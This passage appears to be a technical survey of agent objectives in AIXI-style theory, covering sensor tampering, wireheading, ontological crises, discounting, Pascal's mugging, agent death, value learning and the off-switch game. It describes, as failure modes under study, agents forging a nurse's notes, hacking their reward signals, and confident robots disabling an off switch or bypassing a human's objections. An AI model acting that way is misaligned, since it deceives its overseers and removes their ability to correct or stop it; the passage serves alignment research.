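V(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x), summed over x

where x is the state of the world apart from the sensors. The condition of the sensors drops out of the sum, so the agent can't raise its score merely by altering them. They compare this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people the most pleasant delusions possible. A reward-maximising agent would enter Nozick's machine, and an agent with this kind of utility function would not.

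In their counterexample, the utility of a state is whatever the sensors report about it, so U(s) = d(U′(s)), where U′ is the score that an honest sensor would report. This is a utility function on states of the world, because the sensors are part of the world, but the agent gets the highest possible utility by making its sensors always report 1. So U can score the world rather than the agent's observations and still score the wrong part of the world.

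In practice, the separation may be only approximate. Everitt and Hutter show that if the condition of the sensors can change U by at most ε, tampering can improve a plan's expected utility by at most ε. They suggest that one way to keep ε small is to apply the same simple function to every short stretch of the agent's description of the world and add up the results. If the sensors take up a tiny part of the description, altering them barely changes the total.

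This requires the description to be laid out roughly like the world, and the designers to care about every part of the world about equally. It might suit a goal such as making as many people as possible happy, but not curing one particular patient. Everitt and Hutter suggest it tentatively and think further research should investigate whether the assumptions are plausible.

An agent might also replace a well-chosen U with one that is easier to maximise, but Hibbard proves that his agent wouldn't. The agent uses its present U to evaluate the change, and by that measure a future self that maximises something else can't do better than one that maximises the present U. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program. The last assumption is doubtful for a physical machine,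 because people or other machines may be able to reach the hardware that stores its program.

The same proof applies to agents that maximise reward. They can wirehead without changing their utility function, because wireheading is already a good way to maximise it.

### The program that generates the world

Hibbard's agent relies on a single best model. AIXI's equation already contains every computable world, so one can instead ask U to score each of them. A 2012 proposal, one of several that Wyeth and Hutter cite as earlier alternatives to reward, does this by moving one term. The innermost part of AIXI's equation is

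[rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rewards are outside the sum over programs, so at that point there is no particular program q for a utility function to score. But all the programs in the sum print the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards. The bracket is a constant within the sum and can move inside it:

Σ(q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · 2^(−ℓ(q))

This has the same value as before. But now one can replace the bracket with a function of the program and the actions:

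Σ(q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

The program and the actions together determine everything that happens in that possible world, including events the agent never observes. U can run the program with those actions and check the patient's condition. The agent still uses its percepts to rule out programs, but it no longer tries to make the percepts look good.

Suppose the machine has to choose between two drugs. Every patient who takes drug X reports feeling well. In one program that predicts these reports, the drug cures the infection. In another, which is two bits longer, it relieves the pain but leaves the infection untouched. The first program has probability 0.8 and the second 0.2. In both programs, drug Y cures 90% of patients, and only those patients report feeling well.

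| What U scores | Drug X | Drug Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse's notes | 1 | 0.9 |
| The patient in each program | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A machine that scores the notes chooses X, and one that scores the patient chooses Y.

The 2012 proposal claims that an agent of this kind is in no danger of wireheading. To test the claim, suppose the machine can also leave the patient untreated and forge a note that reads "recovered". Every program predicts that the machine will then read "recovered", so a utility function that scores the notes gives the forgery 1, while one that scores the program gives it 0 because the patient in the program is untreated. A machine with the second utility function has no reason to forge the note, even though forging produces the best possible observations.

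U can guard against the delusion box without anyone specifying which combinations of programs and actions contain a deceived agent, as long as it correctly identifies the patient. For each program in which the notes are accurate, there is another that prints the same notes while the patient stays ill. The sum already contains both, and U only has to score the patient's health in each. But if U identifies the patient's health by the medical record, which is also part of the simulated world, the machine will forge the record, as in Everitt and Hutter's counterexample.

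In the example of the two drugs, both programs predict the same notes after drug X, so no number of notes will change the odds between them. Because the evidence can't settle whether people are really better off, the machine's choice depends on its prior, which is set by the lengths of the programs. If the painkiller program were four bits longer than the other instead of two, the probability of a cure would rise to 16/17, or about 0.94, and the machine would choose X. Switching to a different universal Turing machine could change the lengths by that much.

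The programs also may not contain anything that U could identify as a patient. A program stays in the sum if it prints the right percepts, and it may do this by a shortcut that involves nothing resembling a patient. U could give such programs a score of 0 whatever the machine does. The machine's choice would then depend entirely on the programs where U does identify a patient, even if those had very little weight.

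### Finding people in an unfamiliar model

If U scores the world instead of percepts, the designers must specify how to identify people, diamonds, or whatever they care about in a model that the machine will learn later. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the model themselves and define U on it. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world is in between, because people know a lot about it but can't write a complete model.

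For this middle case, Hibbard proposes that designers supply specifications, such as text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, for the machine to match to structures in its model. A utility function might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The machine would have to find John Smith in its model and then his health.

Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do this matching. In his example with the unseen bit, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and the learned model contains exactly one such variable. If the model contained none, or several, the specification would fail. He says that the agent may then fail too, or may keep learning to try to find a match.

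Even a successful match may not last, because the machine may replace the model in which its designers defined the goal. De Blanc (2011) describes this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and calls such a model an ontology. For example, a machine that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal would no longer be well defined. The machine has to resolve this ontological crisis before it can plan.

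AIXI never has an ontological crisis because its rewards are percepts, and percepts stay the same when theories change. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

His own method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A translation φ assigns to every new state s′ a probability distribution over the old states s. The new utility of a state is then the average of the old utilities:

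U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U_old(s), summed over the old states s

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the opposite direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. If you start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same prediction that the new model gives directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. The best pair of translations minimises the total.

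De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search started from random translations and improved them step by step. The table summarises the best result from ten runs. The last column adds a second, invented goal that gives the four old squares utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

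| New square | Matching old square | Utility: reach the right end | Utility: the further right the better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 1 |

Both columns agree with common sense, but the translation loses some information. Translating the middle square into the old model and back returns the middle square only 28% of the time, and usually gives one of its neighbours.

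De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and meant to open the discussion. The search often stopped at translations that weren't the best, even for this tiny problem, and the method isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, available actions and time-step length stay the same. A machine that moved from classical to quantum physics would need a method for continuous and much more complicated models.

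A deeper problem is that φ matches states by how they behave, and two states can behave alike but differ in value. Suppose the old medical model has a single state for "patient calm and free of symptoms". The new model splits it into two states, one for patients who are well and one for patients the drug has left unable to complain. If both match the old state equally well, they get the same utility. The designers never said which one they wanted, because their model couldn't express the difference.

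The same weakness could bring back the delusion box. Suppose the corridor agent finds a headset that simulates the corridor. At the simulated right end, it sees what it would see at the real one, and its actions appear to have the same effects. If nothing else in the new model distinguishes the simulated end from the real one, the best translation will match both to the old right end and give both a utility of 1, so the agent would be just as satisfied with the headset.

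People face ontological crises too, and de Blanc suggests studying how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Five years after his paper, Everitt and Hutter still listed "ontology identification" among the problems that future work on their agent would have to address.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Researchers had proposed several versions of AIXI with other goals before Wyeth and Hutter, but they say nobody had rigorously defined a general class of utility functions or shown how to define optimal policies for it. They let U be any continuous function that assigns each history a number of at least 0. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future can change U only slightly. AIXI becomes the policy with the highest expected U under the universal mixture of environments. They show that every such U has at least one optimal policy,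 which isn't true of utility functions in general. They also have to assign utilities to histories that break off, because some programs stop producing percepts.

Another theorem shows when a program can approximate the value of the best policy by estimates that rise towards the true value. This holds if U and the agent's beliefs can be approximated in the same way, and if a history that breaks off is given the value of its worst possible continuation. The result doesn't make the agent computable, and Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. But it shows that some of the mathematics developed for rewards also applies to much more general goals.

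Since U still takes a history as its input, it gives the same score to any two worlds that produce the same actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless write that their framework covers the earlier proposals, including the one that scores programs. For an agent with a finite life, one can see how by grouping together all the programs that fit a given history and averaging their utilities:

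U(h) = Σ P(q | h) · U(q, a₁…aₘ), summed over the programs q that fit h

An agent that maximises this U(h) ranks policies exactly as an agent that scores programs does. In the two-drug example, the history "drug X, patient reports feeling well" gets 0.8, the probability that the patient is cured. The score is 0.8 whether the patient is cured or only numb, because nothing in the history distinguishes the two cases. If the machine ordered a blood test that distinguished them, the result would become part of the history, and U(h) would move to 1 or 0.

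A utility function on histories can therefore take account of unobserved facts as far as the history gives evidence about them. But the U in this formula depends on the agent's prior, so a designer who changed the weights on the programs would have to change U as well. Such a U may also fail to meet the conditions of the computability theorem, because it requires updating probabilities on evidence, and Wyeth and Hutter note that this often destroys the property they need. The designer would also have to find the patient in both programs before writing down the 0.8.

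## Time, infinity and the end of the agent

A utility function can score the right things and still fail to determine which policy is best. If one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and another earns 0.5, both totals are infinite, so comparing the totals doesn't show that the first policy is better. The designer first has to decide how much weight to give future rewards.

### How far ahead to count

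The simplest remedy is a fixed lifetime, as in AIXI's equation, which stops adding rewards at step m. In his 2003 paper, Hutter calls the lifetime the only significant arbitrary choice in his model. People seldom know the right lifetime in advance, because how long they keep a system running usually depends on how well it works.

Another remedy is geometric discounting, which uses a constant discount factor γ. If no reward exceeds 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), even over an infinite life. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that this can be justified by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the agent dies at each step.

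An invented example shows how much these numbers matter. A hospital's machine can either keep using an existing drug, for a reward of 1 per week, or spend 20 weeks developing a better one. If it develops the new drug, it earns nothing during those 20 weeks and 2 per week afterwards.

| How the future counts | Existing drug | New drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30-week lifetime | 30 | 20 |
| 52-week lifetime | 52 | 64 |
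| No end, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 14.3 |
| No end, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 163.6 |

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a discount by its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain half of the remaining weight. The effective horizon is about 14 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. With discounting, the agent chooses the new drug whenever the effective horizon is longer than the 20 weeks needed to develop the drug.

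No single horizon suits every task. Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. He also considers discounts that make an agent more farsighted as it ages. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight lies in the next k steps, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter remarks that people aged k years also rarely plan more than k years ahead.

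### Keeping to the plan

An agent that replans at every step may not carry out the plan it started with. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter call a discounting method time-consistent if it causes no such reversal in any environment. A time-consistent agent can still respond to new information, because its plan is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions.

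Hyperbolic discounting isn't time-consistent. It gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ × delay), where κ sets how fast the weight falls. With κ = 0.2 per day, the two payments have these values:

| When the agent compares them | $100 | $110 a day later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days before the first payment | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| On the day of the first payment | 100 | 91.7 |

Under geometric discounting, the choice depends only on whether 110γ is more than 100, and that is the same on both dates.

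Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discounting method is time-consistent exactly when the weights the agent uses later are a constant multiple of its original weights for all remaining steps. If the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent method, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But if each date has its own fixed weight, any schedule is time-consistent, including a fixed lifetime or a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for step k. An agent can therefore become more patient with age without abandoning its plans.

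An agent that knows it will become short-sighted may give up some reward to restrict its own later choices. But Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weights change only slightly over time, as they might through rounding errors, the agent loses only a little, judged by its original weights.

The consistency of geometric discounting doesn't show that it is the right way to value the future. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that rationality doesn't require geometric discounting, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary his assumptions were.

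### Utilities without a limit

Discounting keeps the return finite only if the rewards are bounded. A utility function that counts cured patients is unbounded, which causes problems even when the probability of a vast number of cures is tiny.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks this unlikely and refuses, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can promise more than 1,000 times the value of the wallet. Pascal eventually hands over the wallet for the promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

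Under the universal prior, Pascal would trust larger promises less, but his trust wouldn't fall fast enough to offset their size. Writing 10^(10^10) instead of 10^10 takes only a few more symbols. If those add 20 bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a million, while the number promised goes from 1 followed by ten zeros to 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

De Blanc proves that this makes expected utility useless for such an agent. He assumes that every computable environment has a nonzero probability, with a lower bound that a program can compute. He also assumes that U depends only on percepts and that, for any number, a program can find percepts whose utility is guaranteed to exceed it.

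The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies percepts worth at least B(n). Describing this environment takes little more than describing one of the first n programs, so its probability is at least some positive computable function of n. No computable function stays above B(n) forever, so B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that lower bound for infinitely many n. For each such n, the environment's probability times its utility is at least 1. The sum for expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and is either infinite or undefined.

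This is true of every policy, so argmax can't choose one. More evidence doesn't help, because de Blanc can construct these environments to fit any history.

De Blanc considers several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. A smaller set of environments would work, but the agent might then be unable to learn the true one. An incomputable U can also work, though no machine could calculate it. If U scores something other than percepts, the theorem doesn't apply, but he suspects the argument may extend to some such cases. He thinks the simplest approach may be to give U an upper and a lower limit, which guarantees a finite expectation. His earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) showed that a computable utility function in a similar setting has finite expectations only if it is bounded.

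The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead, by giving less weight to hypotheses in which one agent can affect vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with this prior would refuse to believe it had such power even if the evidence looked overwhelming.

A bounded utility function also has drawbacks. Suppose curing n patients has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), which is always below 1. A machine that expects to cure a million patients has an expected utility of 0.5, so no promise can add more than another 0.5. If paying the mugger lowers its expected utility by 0.001, the machine refuses whenever it thinks his chance of keeping his word is below about 0.002. But it also prefers a guaranteed billion cures to a 99.8% chance of a trillion, because a billion already gives it a utility of 0.999.

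Many people would consider that choice a terrible mistake. A designer who thinks the trillionth patient matters as much as the first can't treat the limit as just a technical fix, because it changes which gambles the machine accepts. Somebody also has to choose the figure of one million, which determines when further cures stop counting for much.

### Always one step later

Even a bounded utility function may have no optimal policy, as an example from Wyeth and Hutter shows. Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it gives 0. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Whenever the agent plans to press, waiting one more step would be better, but if it waits forever it gets 0.

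In Hutter's 2003 paper, an agent that works for √l days in a row earns l days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. If it lives forever, it can always gain by working longer first, so it never takes a holiday.

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can still delay forever. In his 2006 paper, Hutter describes an agent that always considers the next two steps. At each step it plans to press the button at the next one, so it never presses it. Chess programs also often search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious failures of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

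Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition rules the problem out. It requires that, for any infinite history h, the highest and lowest utilities among histories sharing its first n steps both approach U(h) as n grows. The button breaks this condition because, after a million steps without a press, the possible utilities still range from 0, if the agent never presses, to almost 1. Discounting restores continuity, because the value of pressing at step t becomes γ^t × (1 − 1/t), which shrinks towards 0. With γ = 0.9, the best time to press is step 4.

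A best policy can exist even when U isn't continuous. Suppose U is 1 if the agent never presses the button and 0 if it ever does. The best policy is never to press it, but U isn't continuous, because the agent could still press the button after any number of steps. A designer who wants a permanent prohibition would have to make violations in the distant future count for less, or give up the general guarantee that a best policy exists.

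A designer can also settle for a policy that is nearly best. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, the 2012 proposal for scoring programs instead of percepts, suggests choosing a tiny margin at the start and following any policy within that margin of the highest achievable value. For a margin of 0.001, pressing at step 1,001 is good enough. The agent has to keep its first policy, because if it chose again at every step, it could keep postponing the press.

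### When the history breaks off

Some of the programs in AIXI's sum stop printing percepts, and AIXI can't filter them all out, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent that receives no new percept can't act again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

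Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how this affects a choice. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the history has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on, for a value of

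2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore chooses the safe policy.

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the agent prefer the risky policy, whereas in ordinary utility theory adding a constant to U changes no decision. The safe policy's value falls from 1 to 0, but the risky policy's falls only from 2/3 to 1/3, because the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive. If the designer subtracts 3 instead, every reward is negative, and the risky policy is worth −1/3, compared with −2 for the safe one. An action that ended the history immediately would be better still, with a value of 0.

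Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards can't be negative, it avoids certain death whenever some alternative has a positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Designers can make adding a constant to the rewards harmless again by including the death state explicitly and adding the same constant to its reward.

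Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to end itself would do so once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act that a clever agent might find a way around. But they concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. The agent might, for example, treat anyone who tried to keep it running as an obstacle.

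Survival can also mislead an agent that doesn't know its environment about its risk of death. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 10% chance of death at each step and the other includes none. After surviving 50 steps, it considers the safe hypothesis about 194 times as likely. Its death would refute that hypothesis, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes almost always approaches zero, whatever the real danger. But if it has always avoided a cliff, it may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

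### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may have stopped making predictions while the world continues. On this view, the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history, and the agent has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one.

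To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for dealing with that set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. In their setting, this makes the agent pessimistic, because it values each policy at the lowest expected utility the policy has under any distribution in the set.

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so pessimism gives the same values as assuming death. But in the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. This raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

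Another option is normalisation, which scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, so the agent ignores the danger. The table compares the readings before and after subtracting 1 from every reward, including the lowest possible one.

| Reading of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 1 | Risky, minus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
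| Pessimism, lowest reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Pessimism, lowest reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction changes the agent's choice only under the death reading. Under pessimism, the choice depends on the lowest reward the designer lists as possible, even if no action in this environment ever gives it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

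A designer can also use the lowest reward to make an agent cautious. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) can't rule out that an event it has never seen will trigger a reward of −L at every step from then on. Suppose L is 1,000, familiar work earns 0.9 per step and an untried scheme earns 1 unless it triggers the penalty. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the penalty is enough to make the agent stay with the familiar work. The same caution would deter it from trying harmless new methods, so it learns partly through exploratory periods under a mentor's control. These periods take up a shrinking share of its time.

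## Objectives that leave the utility function to be learned

Every agent described so far needs somebody to supply its utility function, or the rewards that stand in for one. Even a simple goal leaves many details to decide. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The designers would have to decide, for example, whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts once there is no paper left to clip. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Petersen discusses, thinks it hopeless to write out a complete human goal in code, because a programmer would have to define a word like "happiness" using mathematical operators and memory addresses.

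A designer could instead specify what counts as evidence about U and let the machine work out the rest. Researchers call such a machine a value learner. It scores an outcome by averaging over candidate utility functions:

score(outcome) = Σ P(U | evidence) · U(outcome), summed over the candidates U

Suppose a hospital's machine must choose between surgery and a drug. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the patient caring more about recovering quickly and 1/2 to the patient caring more about avoiding pain. The utilities in this example are invented.

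| Plan | Patient wants speed (0.5) | Patient wants little pain (0.5) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Drug | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Asking is worth 2 more than the best guess, so the machine has a reason to ask even though nobody programmed it to. A machine already certain of U would gain nothing by asking.

But the average requires a common scale, and as with Ann and Ben, the designers have to choose one. Multiplying the "little pain" column by ten would raise surgery's score to 15 and the drug's to 32, so a machine that couldn't ask would switch to the drug.

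### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's proposal in *Learning What to Value* replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with an average of this kind. In the notation used here, the agent chooses

a = argmax over a of Σ P(h | past, a) · Σ U(h) · P(U | h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories h, and the inner sum runs over candidate utility functions U. P(h | past, a) is the probability that the agent's complete history will be h, given what has happened so far and the next action a. U(h) is the score that U gives h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in h, including evidence the agent hasn't yet received.

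The last term makes the agent judge a plan by what it will know at the end. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone can find out which at a small loss of utility. If it judged the plan by its present even mixture of "go home" and "go to work", both addresses would look equally good and finding out would look like a waste. If it uses the mixture it will have after finding out, the information is worth the loss.

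The same essay points out that the inner sum depends only on h. One can therefore call it U*(h) and treat a value learner as an ordinary agent with a utility function on histories. Dewey's formula is a way to specify such a function, and like the others, it gives the same score to any two worlds that produce the same history.

Value learning differs from reward learning in how the machine treats feedback. Suppose the machine's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". According to the notes for *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a reward learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, which is a form of wireheading. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else, so it gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, because a remark obtained that way is a poor clue.

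A participant in the group objected that the feedback fits two goals equally well: being friendly and making the owner say so. That is true, and which goal the agent pursues depends on P(U | h), which the formula doesn't specify and the designer has to supply. If P(U | h) gives most of its weight to "whatever makes the owner say the word", the value learner will behave just like the reward learner.

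### The criterion in Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's version of the formula scores worlds instead of histories:

argmax over y of Σ P(w | E, y) · Σ U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

Here y is an action, E is the evidence so far and w is a possible world. V(U) is the statement that U satisfies the "value criterion", Bostrom's name for whatever makes a utility function the right one. V does not stand for expected value here. Armstrong (2015) uses the same formula in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* but writes C(u), for "correct", instead of V(U).

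P(w | E, y) is the machine's prediction of what the world is like and how the action will change it. U(w) is the score one candidate utility function gives to world w. P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this candidate is the right one if w is the actual world. This probability can lie between 0 and 1, so the machine can remain morally uncertain even when it knows every relevant fact.

Suppose the criterion is that U must match what the patient would choose after a full explanation. In one possible world, a patient who refuses surgery understands it and dislikes the risk. In another, the patient has misread the leaflet. Talking to the patient changes the probabilities of these worlds, and therefore the weights on the candidate utility functions, but it can't change the rule that links each world to a utility function. If the designers had chosen "whatever the patient last said" as the criterion,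 the machine would follow a refusal based on a misreading, and no later evidence would reveal a mistake by the machine's own standard.

The criterion therefore carries the whole specification problem. The reading group's notes list three candidates from Bostrom's book.

- Yudkowsky's proposal points to a concept that people talk about and has the machine pursue whatever their words refer to.
- Bostrom's "Hail Mary" has the machine pursue whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values.
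- Paul Christiano's proposal defines a virtual human mathematically, as the simplest system that fits detailed data about a real one. The machine pursues what this virtual human would report as its values after a great deal of computation.

Each of these objectives replaces a list of values with a description of where to find them, and that description has to be as exact as the list would have been. Petersen concludes that the approach pushes most of the problem back a step. He also describes a more general difficulty, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine revises its final goal by some standard, such as V in Bostrom's formula, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

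Petersen tries to avoid the dilemma by using coherence as the standard. A machine could start with a vague goal and make it more specific by making it cohere with its beliefs, much as people work out what they "really" want. He thinks this makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. But he accepts that the link between coherence and ethics is controversial, since a thoroughly coherent Caligula who maximises suffering seems possible. His argument therefore also relies on certain beliefs he expects any superintelligence to have.

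### Learning from a person who wants to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour. Its traditional form assumes that the person simply acts as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They treat the problem as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward at each step:

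R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the parameters θ, which describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ, and the human knows this prior. Both players gain from the robot's success, so they both have a reason to help the robot learn θ.

The action that best teaches a robot a person's preferences can differ from the one she would choose if she weren't teaching it. Suppose a woman cooks one dinner while a robot watches, and the robot then cooks the next 30. She rates fresh fish at 6 and meat at 5, but tonight's fish is old and she would rate it at only 4. If she cooks meat, the robot infers that she prefers meat and keeps cooking it, so the 31 dinners are worth 31 × 5 = 155. If she cooks the old fish, she loses 1 point tonight, but the robot infers that she prefers fish and cooks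 it fresh from then on, so the dinners are worth 4 + 30 × 6 = 184.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, explains that finding the best pair of policies means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. It also cautions that teaching optimally requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so an ordinary demonstration may be easier. But if the woman cooks normally while the robot assumes that she is teaching, it will draw the wrong conclusion from the meat.

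### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that has utility U_a for a human. It can act immediately and bypass the human, perhaps by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain of U_a.

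If the human knows U_a and decides correctly, the options are worth

act: E[U_a]
switch off: 0
wait: E[max(U_a, 0)]

Waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, because the human lets good actions go ahead and stops bad ones. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6, since the human blocks the action if it would do harm. The robot's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone. If the robot knew that the action was worth +1, waiting and acting would both be worth 1, and it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

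Now suppose the human makes the right decision only 80% of the time. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, waiting is worth 0.8p − 0.4(1 − p).

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Wait, human always right | Wait, human right 80% of the time | Choice with the fallible human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.68 | Act |
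| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.788 | Act |

A confident robot bypasses the fallible human because it expects the human to block more good actions than bad ones. With p = 0.6, the robot does better to wait if the human is right more than about 57% of the time, and to switch itself off if the human is right less often.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance this requires. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps deferring and is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from the preferences the human communicates. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from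 disabling the switch but not sufficient, as the row for 0.9 shows.

The table uses the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good when an accurate estimate would be 0.1. By the accurate estimate, acting is worth −1.7 and waiting for the fallible human is worth −0.28. The robot acts, and it interprets the human's objections as the kind of mistake that humans make 20% of the time.

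More evidence usually corrects a bad estimate, but it can't raise the probability of a utility function that the prior excluded. Even with a better prior, the robot becomes less uncertain as it learns, so it has less reason to wait. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It does no harm if the robot has converged on the right U, but a robot that has converged on the wrong one stops deferring when people most need it to defer. The signalling paper leaves open how its results depend on the prior, and notes that in practice the two sides are unlikely to share knowledge of one.

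### Why behaviour does not determine values

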